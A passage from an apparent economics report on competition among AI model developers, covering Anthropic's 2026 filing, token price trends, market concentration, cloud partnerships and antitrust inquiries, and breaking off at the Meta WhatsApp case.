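Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, giving a rare view of a frontier developer's finances, and added its third-quarter accounts a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts operating expenses at $17.5 billion. The research firm Sacra calculates that revenue was 1.72 times the company's compute and infrastructure expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. The compute figures below are derived from these ratios.

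| Anthropic in 2026, in billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure (implied) | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Revenue grew 47 percent between the two quarters, and spending on compute grew about 77 percent. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute that it bought at short notice, for much more than it pays under its multi-year contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The faster growth in compute spending therefore may not show the kind of rising running cost that would make a market fail the natural-monopoly test.

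But a shortage caused the rise in cost, rather than Anthropic's size. Two companies sharing its customers would have needed just as many chips for inference, just as urgently, so the rise doesn't show that two firms would have served them more cheaply.

Applying the test to Anthropic requires knowing how much of the $9.9 billion was fixed. If a quarter went on training and research, a second identical developer would add 25 percent to the compute bill; if three quarters did, it would add 75 percent. Sacra warns that its ratio covers more than serving customers and so isn't a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), which predates the public filing, estimated a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. That implies direct costs of sales of about $6.5 billion, more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic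 spent on all its compute. Unless its other costs of sales were large, the true margin was higher and inference cost less than PitchBook estimated.

The accounts support Goldstein and Salib much better on the size of the market. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while the cost of training frontier models has grown about threefold a year over the long run. Even at the third quarter's slower growth rate, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year. If the rest of the market grows like this, it can pay for several developers despite rising costs, as the entry models require. Anthropic also estimated that price reductions on new models and contract discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue since the second quarter, which suggests that it faces competition.

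Money has not been scarce either. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes a disagreement over whether private investors could pay for ever larger models or governments would have to help. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had reached the frontier on a net total of only about $10 billion of outside money. This is strong evidence that entry was possible, but Anthropic started in 2021, when training runs were far cheaper, and later paid for much of its growth from sales. A company starting now would need more money before it had any customers.

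The largest number in the filing, and the hardest to interpret, is the roughly $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says these commitments extend over the next two decades. The total excludes a further estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

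Only the part of the $895 billion that goes to training and research belongs in the test as F, because only that part would have to exist twice with two developers. Much of the capacity will serve customers, and two developers with half the customers each would each need about half as much of it. Spread evenly over twenty years, the full commitments come to about $45 billion a year, less than the $68 billion that Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

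The commitments matter more as a barrier to entry. Anthropic must pay under its contracts even if demand is lower than expected, so the cost is largely sunk. In return, it expects to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. A newcomer without such contracts would have to pay the higher short-term price for the compute behind every answer it sold. Goldstein and Salib's cheap follower can train a model, but it still needs chips to run it, and in the summer of 2026 even Anthropic couldn't get enough at the long-term price.

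## Market data: prices, entry, turnover and switching

According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for work such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 by April 2026. High costs haven't kept newcomers out, but one company could still hold most of the market. Prices, sales and usage give a better idea of how much the newcomers matter.

The most detailed records are in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data on prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It also examines how businesses use models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft, and a third works partly for Amazon. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only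 OpenRouter data.

### How fast prices are falling

Within two years, the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what GPT-4 had cost. By comparison, long-distance calls took 15 years to become about 90 percent cheaper after telephone deregulation, according to a passage from the journal version that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The passage attributes the fall in model prices to more efficient models, better hardware and competition. These causes are hard to separate, and even a monopolist would cut prices if its costs fell far enough.

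The price customers paid per token hardly changed because they kept moving to better models. On OpenRouter, input tokens (the text a customer sends) averaged close to $1 per million throughout 2025.

The OECD's index of language-model prices, which allows for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. André, Betin and colleagues introduced the method in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025), and OECD's *AIKoD data* explains how it measures price and quality. The OECD collects list prices from cloud companies' websites and averages them when several companies offer the same model. It assumes that three quarters of tokens are input and one quarter are output, the text the model writes. A model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens therefore has a price of

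0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $8 = $3.50.

Providers of reasoning models also charge for hidden tokens that the customer never sees. If a model writes three hidden tokens for each visible one, each visible token effectively costs four times the listed output price, and the price should be $9.50. The OECD adjusts for this, but its note inverts the multiplier by dividing visible tokens by all output tokens, which would make the model look cheaper. The error is probably in the note rather than the index. The OECD measures quality as a weighted average of test scores on high-school, graduate-level and novel problems, together with people's preferences between models' answers.

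Estimates of how much prices have fallen vary widely because they hold quality constant in different ways. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year. In June a rival releases an equally good one for $1, and the original developer releases a much better one for $10. The old model's price hasn't changed, but the lowest price for that level of quality has dropped by 90 percent. An index that covers every model on sale and adjusts for quality will usually show a drop between zero and 90 percent.

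Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compared these approaches using more than 21,000 list prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given standard. Epoch AI defined that standard by completed tasks.

| What the estimate follows | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each existing model's own list price | Zhu | 7% |
| List prices of all models on sale, allowing for quality | Zhu | 40% |
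| The same, with a different measure of quality | OECD | about 50% |
| The cheapest model at a given level of performance | *The Price of Progress* | 80–90% |
| The cheapest way to complete a given task | Epoch AI | 92% |
| The cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 | Demirer and colleagues | 97% |

Developers appear to compete mostly by releasing better models at similar prices, rather than by cutting the prices of existing models. On OpenRouter, the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8 percent of weeks. This looks more like Sutton's model, in which firms compete to improve quality, than Bertrand's, in which they compete on price.

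Zhu's estimate of a 40 percent fall has a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. When Zhu removed six tests whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the estimate dropped to about 29 percent, and the margin of error then included no fall. The whole decline came in 2025, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Businesses started paying less per token in 2026. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that customers of Ramp, which manages spending for American businesses, paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by early September. Some of the fall came from price cuts, including an 80 percent cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. But customers also chose cheaper, less capable models, so the fall in the average overstates how much prices fell for models of the same quality.

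Ramp's figures also contain some direct evidence of market power. In September, Anthropic's customers paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's paid 48 cents. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, thought that Anthropic probably had some pricing power, but that it was weakening as OpenAI used lower prices to gain a larger share of tokens. A different mix of models could explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that customers don't treat the two companies' models as interchangeable, which gives Anthropic more control over its price than a commodity seller has, though far from monopoly power.

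### Who is entering the market

The number of developers that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. But 75 of the 85 made open-weight models, and the number making closed models had stayed at 10 since April. These counts are cumulative, so they don't fall when a company leaves the market.

Entry was even faster among companies that host other developers' models. Their number rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each. None of these hosts needs to pay for training, so their entry is weak evidence of how many companies can afford to train a frontier model.

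The OECD also counts the developers with a model on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning that no other model offers the same quality for less. That number rose from two to eight over three years, and models usually stayed on the frontier for only a few months. Earlier, the OECD (2025) described five or six developers alternating at the frontier and about ten others close behind.

The OECD's count of eight companies on its frontier is good evidence of competition on value for money. But a small, cheap model can be on that frontier while being far less capable than the best models, so the count doesn't mean that eight companies could replace the leading developer for a customer who needs the best model available.

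### Open-weight models are cheap but less popular

Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open-weight model costs about 87 percent less than a closed model of the same measured intelligence. If the closed model costs $3 per million tokens, the open-weight model would cost about 40 cents. Customers still buy most of their tokens from developers of closed models.

In data from Demirer and colleagues, the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then returned to 25 percent by December as customers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from xAI. The August figure contradicts the statement in their introduction that the share was consistently below 30 percent.

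If open-weight models were perfect substitutes for closed ones, few people would pay eight times as much for a closed model. Test scores may miss differences that matter in practice, or customers may worry about privacy, reputation and support. Ordinary businesses use open-weight models even less. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from Ramp, estimates that at most 6.4 percent of businesses that spend money on AI use them. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every business that pays a service like OpenRouter as a user of open-weight models, and these services also sell closed ones.

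The technical gap between open-weight and closed models is fairly small. It has been roughly three to nine months since mid-2023, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 talk about tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even an open model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card could match the frontier within about a year.

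The lag has stayed in this range while training costs have risen steeply, which supports Goldstein and Salib's expectation that fast following will continue. But the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. The comparison covers only released models, like the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used.

Competition between hosts offers a rare chance to see how buyers respond to price alone, because the product is the same. Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens. That response is much smaller than in Bertrand's model, where the cheapest host would take every customer.

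An elasticity of 1.11 does not show that hosts have great market power, because the estimate depends on day-to-day price differences and many customers probably take longer than a day to react. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability. A firm that faced this elasticity permanently would maximize its profit with a Lerner index of 1/1.11, or 0.90, which means charging ten times its marginal cost. That is hard to believe when some models have more than 20 hosts.

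If all hosts cut their prices together, total sales would rise by a smaller percentage than one host's sales do when it cuts its price alone, since some of that host's new customers come from other hosts. A general price cut could therefore reduce total spending on AI in the short run and leave less money to cover training costs. Over longer periods, new uses have made up for this, and token sales have grown enormously.

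### Turnover without much switching

The leading developer on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic reached 50 percent of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40 percent around midyear, and xAI took a large share after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

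OpenRouter is a poor guide to the wider market, though. It handles just under 1 percent of the business of running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It exists to make switching easy, so it attracts people who want to switch. Many of its customers are young companies that build apps, and nearly half of recent usage was for programming.

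Even on OpenRouter, new models took few customers from rival developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while other companies' models were barely affected. Grok Code Fast 1 became very popular, but no other leading model visibly lost usage. Total usage was growing so fast that a company could become the leader by attracting new work.

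MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on a workshop where Fradkin presented these results, notes that users often stayed with older models after a better one appeared. Testing a replacement may be expensive, or people may have built their software around the old model's behavior. However, the data show total usage for each model, so customers switching in opposite directions would cancel each other out.

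Consumer chatbots show a similar pattern. ChatGPT's share of visits to seven chatbot websites fell from 73.1 percent in October 2025 to 56.6 percent a year later, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Its visits fell only 2 percent, from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion. Total visits to the seven sites rose 27 percent, and nearly all the growth went to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

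Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses in much the same way. The percentages below are the shares of American businesses on Ramp that paid each company. They come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and Kharazian's update on August.

| Month | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
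| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| August 2026 | 39.8% | 43.8% |

OpenAI lost its lead but had more paying businesses at the end than at the beginning. This is encouraging for newcomers, because they can grow quickly without winning over a leader's existing customers. However, once most potential customers already have a supplier, user inertia would protect the leader.

### Using more than one supplier

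Multi-homing would weaken that protection. On Azure, the share of businesses using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But for most of those businesses, a single model accounted for more than 90 percent of usage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting rather than regularly choosing different models for different jobs.

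Azure data are a poor measure of loyalty to a developer because OpenAI made almost all the widely used models there during the period. A business that used two OpenAI models counted as multi-homing even if it had never tried a competitor. A business that used OpenAI on Azure and Anthropic on Amazon's cloud could count as using only one model.

*Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian) uses Ramp's payment data to report that 16 percent of businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Some may want one model for their engineers and another for their sales staff. Others may be trying out a second supplier and will later drop one, in which case the overlap will shrink. Kharazian considers both explanations possible, and the payment data can't distinguish between them.

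Even a little-used second supplier can be valuable to a customer. A business that has already connected its software to Claude can threaten to move more work there if OpenAI raises prices. The threat is weaker if the business's prompts and tools work well only with OpenAI's models.

### How concentration depends on the market

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

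Momentic's figures for October 2026 give ChatGPT 56.6 percent of web visits, Gemini 24.7, Claude 11.7, DeepSeek 3.5, Grok 1.9, Perplexity 0.8 and Microsoft Copilot 0.7. The index is therefore

56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,970.

ChatGPT alone contributes about 3,200. The same calculation for October 2025 gives about 5,580, so concentration fell considerably within a year. It is still high, equivalent to that of a market with about two and a half firms of equal size.

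Measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. Korinek and Vipra attributed 69 percent of generative AI spending at the end of 2023 to OpenAI's models, with 39 percent going to OpenAI's own products and 30 percent to Microsoft's. Google had 7 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one seller, and at least 2,470 if they count as two. Two companies that sell the same model can compete on price and service, but that competition doesn't protect customers if the model falls behind.

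Market shares differ between apps and websites. At the start of 2026, ChatGPT had 45.3 percent of the app market, Gemini had 25.2 percent and Grok had 15.2 percent, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Grok's share of web visits that January was only 3.5 percent.

| Market | Date | Leader and share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI spending, OpenAI and Microsoft separate | End of 2023 | OpenAI, 39% | At least 2,470 |
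| Generative AI spending, OpenAI and Microsoft combined | End of 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft, 69% | At least 4,810 |
| Chatbot apps | Start of 2026 | ChatGPT, 45.3% | 2,920–3,120 |
| Chatbot websites, worldwide | January 2026 | ChatGPT, 64.5% | 4,740 |
| Chatbot websites, worldwide | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 3,970 |
| Chatbot websites, United States | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 62.9% | 4,460 |
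| Programming on OpenRouter | 2025 | Anthropic, later xAI | 3,000–5,000 |

Every row shows a highly concentrated market by the American standard, but the web figures overstate the concentration. Momentic leaves out Meta's assistant and large Chinese ones such as Doubao and Qwen. If these accounted for a fifth of all visits, the worldwide index for October 2026 would be below 3,000. Web visits also miss people who use Gemini on an Android phone or Copilot inside Windows. The leader can also differ by country. In Italy, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in September.

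Ramp's business figures can't go into the index, because a business that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic counts twice. As The Decoder notes, the figures also show how many companies pay each developer rather than how much they spend. Even with a complete record of tokens sold, market shares would depend on whether they were measured by volume or by revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic sold equal numbers of tokens at their September 2026 prices, each would have half the market by volume, but Anthropic would have 65 percent by revenue.

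Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Anthropic's models for most of 2025, until Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead. Usage was much more concentrated in programming than across OpenRouter as a whole, because different developers led in different kinds of work. Translation was the most concentrated category, with a concentration index near 8,000, roughly that of a market split between two firms with shares of 89 and 11 percent.

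Yet translation customers paid 17 cents per million input tokens, among the lowest prices of any use. Many models can translate well enough, so the leader would probably lose its customers if it charged much more, as Hovenkamp's argument about market share implies. A coding customer who needs one of the two or three best models has fewer alternatives, even though the index for programming is lower.

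### Larger bills, subsidies and tipping

A job can cost more even when token prices fall. If the price per token halves but an AI agent uses five times as many tokens to finish a job, the job costs two and a half times as much. The OECD warns that agents can raise token use by orders of magnitude. *The Price of Progress* found that running frontier models was becoming more expensive even as the price of any given level of performance fell.

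It is harder to say whether the same job has become cheaper. Epoch AI's estimate implies that its cost has fallen very quickly. Zhu found no clear fall in the cost of a completed task, but had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months and could cover few of the cheapest models. Because of these limits, Zhu's result doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate. Customers may be paying more mainly because they now give AI longer and harder jobs. If so, their higher bills are not evidence that developers are overcharging.

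Prices could also be low because investors are paying part of the cost. Korinek and Vipra saw some signs in 2024 that developers were charging less than it cost to run their models, though they cautioned that this is hard to establish in a young industry. xAI helped Grok Code Fast 1 spread by making it free in a popular coding app. If rivals run out of money first, a company that gained market share this way can raise prices later.

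Anthropic doesn't seem to be selling below its running costs, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its total spending on compute. The same may not be true of OpenAI, whose customers pay about half as much per token.

Like Korinek and Vipra, the OECD worries that AI will follow earlier digital markets. Competition in search and social media eroded gradually as a few companies gained control over things their rivals needed, and the supply of AI chips and cloud computing is already far more concentrated than the supply of models. If chatbots were tipping in the same way, one of them should be steadily gaining share. ChatGPT's share of web visits rose for four months in a row after May 2026, from 53.7 to 57.4 percent, before Claude's growth pushed it down again in October.

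## Official inquiries and court cases: chips, cloud, partnerships and distribution

Market data can show that a developer is losing customers, but the cause may be a private contract that does not appear in any price list. Competition authorities have the legal power to demand such contracts.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over internal papers about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In each partnership, a company that rents out computing power had invested in a developer that needed a great deal of it. FTC staff reported the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

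The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw their investments as linked to the developers' promises to buy their cloud services, although at least one had said publicly that the two were separate. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. An economist relying only on press releases could have suspected the link but not confirmed it.

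The FTC blacked out business secrets in the study, so readers often can't tell which company wrote what. Staff collected documents only from the five partners, not from the start-ups or rival cloud companies that the deals might have harmed. They also did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

### What the authorities were worried about

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began earlier. Its first report, in September 2023, described possible risks and proposed principles for the industry. By April 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, was saying that the CMA had moved from curiosity to "real concerns". These concerns were about competition rather than the threat to humanity that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *AI apocalypse or market domination* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, noted that the CMA did not expect AI models to end humanity.

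Cardell feared a repeat of the "winner takes all dynamics" that had produced a few powerful digital platforms. According to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*, Cardell described three ways this could happen: companies that control essential inputs might withhold them from rivals, companies with many existing customters might steer them towards their own AI, and partnerships might spread power from one market to the next. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* reports that the CMA had identified some 90 partnerships. The CMA planned to use new powers over routes to customers, such as office software and mobile phones, but left open whether any particular partnership did harm.

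Autorité de la concurrence's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises the French competition authority's inquiry, which took less than five months. The authority consulted ten industry associations and about 40 companies and other parties. It heard a wider range of views than the FTC, but companies answering a public consultation can choose what to reveal. The authority listed many practices that could be illegal, such as discriminatory access to chips, but did not find that any particular AI company had engaged in them. It also concluded that existing law was adequate.

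In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the FTC warned in a joint statement about a few firms controlling essential inputs and incumbents entrenching their power, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). The statement offered no new evidence and did not commit any of them to bringing a case.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about its staff report. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC announcement that partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part and stressed that AI could drive innovation and growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Ferguson became chair three days later. In August 2025, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance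 as uncertain.

Despite these differences, the authorities shared the basic concern that companies may gain power over AI models by controlling related markets. A developer could have the best model and the lowest costs and still fail because a competitor controlled its chips, data centres or route to customers. Economists call this *foreclosure*. It could produce a single winner even where the market for models has room for several, so the evidence on training costs can't rule it out.

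### Scarce chips

In 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use. The three largest cloud companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. The OECD takes both figures from Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia supplied a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. That is about a third lower than Nvidia's share of GPUs because Epoch also counted the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are not GPUs. Epoch's estimate better shows how much the whole industry depends on Nvidia, while the GPU share better reflects the choice facing a developer whose software runs only on GPUs.

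Many developers are in that position because they use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which works only with Nvidia's chips. A developer that wants to change chips has to rewrite the software that controls them. The French authority was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, since a supplier of scarce chips might favour the customers it partly owns.

The shortage was severe in 2023, when developers waited months for chips. In documents the FTC obtained, one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs and that this led to hoarding. A cloud company also wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign long contracts.

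None of this proves foreclosure, because a company with too few chips has to turn someone away. But a shortage changes the incentives. Suppose a start-up wants $100 million of computing, on which a cloud company would earn $40 million, and the cloud company owns a quarter of a rival of the start-up. Normally, refusing the start-up would be profitable only if it raised the rival's profits by more than $160 million, because the cloud company gets a quarter of the gain. Refusing would also not help the rival if the start-up could rent the chips elsewhere.

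In a shortage, the cloud company can refuse the start-up and rent the same chips to another customer at the same price. The refusal costs it nothing, and any benefit to its partner is extra profit. A shortage therefore makes foreclosure cheapest and also hardest to distinguish from ordinary rationing. Internal papers explaining why a company turned a customer away would help, but the published part of the FTC report contains no such explanation.

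### Cloud contracts and investments by suppliers

By early 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and about $2.55 billion from Google. In return, the AI developers gave the cloud companies shares or rights to profits and promised to spend much of the money with them. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years.

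This circular spending can give a cloud company an advantage over ordinary investors. Suppose it invests $4 billion, the developer spends the same amount on its cloud, and each dollar of service costs 60 cents to provide. The cloud company has then paid $2.4 billion for a stake that would cost a pension fund $4 billion. The advantage disappears in a shortage, when the cloud company could have sold the same computing to someone else at full price. The cloud company could also limit its losses by reusing the machines if the developer failed, as one company noted in its internal papers.

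Some contracts also limited how developers could sell their models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or use a substantially better model to attract customers to its own service. Such terms protect the cloud company's investment but also stop the developer from competing with its distributor.

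The cloud companies learned a great deal about developers that were also their competitors. One saw weekly revenue figures. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, a form of distillation, and the partner had agreed to share them. That investor was a fast follower that also received part of the leader's revenue.

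Switching cloud providers takes time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. FTC staff worried that spending commitments and technical barriers would turn developers into permanent customers.

So far, the two developers in the study have not been locked in to a single supplier. OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft loosened in January 2025, and in November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. The same month, Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic could now sell its models through all three large clouds. These deals are good evidence against permanent lock-in, but they also add to circular spending, and few smaller developers could have negotiated them.

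The large cloud companies' combined share has changed little. Synergy Research Group put the three leaders at about two thirds of cloud infrastructure spending at the end of 2023 and about 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Synergy defines the market differently from the source of the 74 percent figure, so its two numbers can be compared with each other but not with that one. The cost of competing is rising steeply. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, with forecasts of $660 billion for 2026.

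### Hiring a company without buying it

A large company can also absorb a rival by hiring its people. Microsoft made a deal in 2024 to hire most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.ai, whose chief executive became one of three people leading work on Gemini. Amazon put Adept's former chief executive in charge of one of its AI units.

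Merger rules usually apply when one company gains control of another. In these deals the start-up stays legally independent, and the buyer pays for a licence to its technology. Competition may suffer about as much as it would in a takeover, because a developer that has lost its researchers is unlikely to produce another frontier model. The French authority considered that such hiring could fall under merger control, or count as an attempt to exclude a competitor.

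Whether a deal harms competition depends on what would have happened without it. If Inflection was going to run out of money anyway, the market would have lost that rival even without Microsoft's deal. Korinek and Vipra explain these deals by saying that start-ups saw the market had room for fewer developers. If they are right, hiring is as much a result of concentration as a cause. Investors may even be more willing to fund a new developer if they know that a large company could later hire its team at a good price.

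Chip companies have used the method too. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designed inference chips, and hired its founder and other senior staff. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion. This deal deserves closer attention than Inflection's because Nvidia already had a large share of the AI chip market, and Groq was one of the few companies offering developers a different kind of chip.

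### Default placement and bundling

The French authority returned to AI in 2026 to study *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Its staff built their own agents and gave them 550 shopping tasks, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. Such tests produce evidence that neither a consultation nor a company's files would contain.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, published that July, concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the market. It found that entering the market is easier than growing in it. A newcomer can build an agent on another company's model, but then has to reach users who already have an assistant on their phone or in their office software. Google can put Gemini on Android phones and Microsoft can put Copilot in Windows, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no operating system of their own.

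Default placement helps an assistant because users tend to keep what they are given, while bundling helps by making it seem free. If an office package costs $30 a month with an assistant included, a rival assistant at $20 a month has to be worth $20 more to the buyer than the included one. The rival may lose even if its product is better and cheaper to run.

ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot without either advantage. Copilot had both, yet it received less than 1 percent of chatbot web visits in October 2026, though some people use it inside Windows instead. Android alone can't explain Gemini's growth, because Gemini's models also improved. Default placement seems to help a good assistant much more than a poor one.

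Distribution may matter more for agents. An agent that books a trip needs access to the user's calendar, email and payment details, and the company that owns the phone's software can decide which agents get that access. The French authority therefore wants agents to work with other companies' services, and it wants users to be able to take their data with them.

### Integration can also add competition

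A company that operates at several levels of the industry can threaten rivals at one level while adding welcome competition at another. Google began designing AI chips, called TPUs, for its own use, and they are now the most important alternative to Nvidia's. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs.

Integration can lower costs because it removes a supplier's profit margin. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A cloud company that designs an equally good chip and has it made at the same cost saves $30,000 on each one. If the design costs $3 billion, the project pays for itself after 100,000 chips. Google and Amazon can easily use that many, but a small cloud company can't, so the savings give an advantage to companies that are already large.

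The partnerships helped increase competition in AI chips. Anthropic gave Amazon detailed advice on its Trainium chips, and at least one cloud company in the FTC study saw its investment as a way to ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips. Nvidia could see that motive as foreclosure, but such investments give everyone who buys chips another supplier.

When the FTC reported, developers could use Google's and Amazon's chips only by renting them through those companies' clouds, so a developer that wanted to rely less on Nvidia had to rely more on a cloud company. This has begun to change. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete systems built around them. If other developers can buy them too, Google's integration will have created a market for a second kind of chip.

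Authorities therefore can't assume that integration is harmful. They have to ask whether a company is using its position to offer something new or to withhold something others need, and the same company may be doing both.

### The Google search decision

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US government's case against Google that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Chatbots hardly featured in that trial, but they were a central subject of the hearings on remedies in 2025. In his decision that September, Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

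Mehta treated AI first as a rival to search. People had begun asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and AI developers had the money and technology to compete better than any conventional search engine had in years. He saw this as a reason to be cautious about drastic remedies, and he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying for default placement.

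The decision also sought to protect competition in AI by barring Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, as well as for search and Chrome. Although the government had not shown that Google had a monopoly in chatbots, without this rule Google could have used the contracts that protected its search engine to gain control of chatbots, the product most likely to replace it. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. In December 2025, Mehta limited default deals for search and AI apps to one year.

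These two views of AI are in tension. Chatbots strong enough to constrain Google without a break-up should need less protection, but they are a poor reason for leniency if Google can capture them through distribution. Mehta's compromise makes sense if the outcome is still open, though it leaves Google free to win each annual contract by paying the most. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed the next month.

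In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out other chatbots, and a judge in Texas allowed the suit to go ahead. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its own AI models, including those behind Siri, on Google's Gemini. ChatGPT's position on the iPhone was evidently less secure than xAI had feared. But the change did little for smaller developers, because Apple had turned to another large company.

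### Meta's ban on rival assistants

The clearest test of power over distribution is a European case about WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp to ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, leaving only Meta AI.

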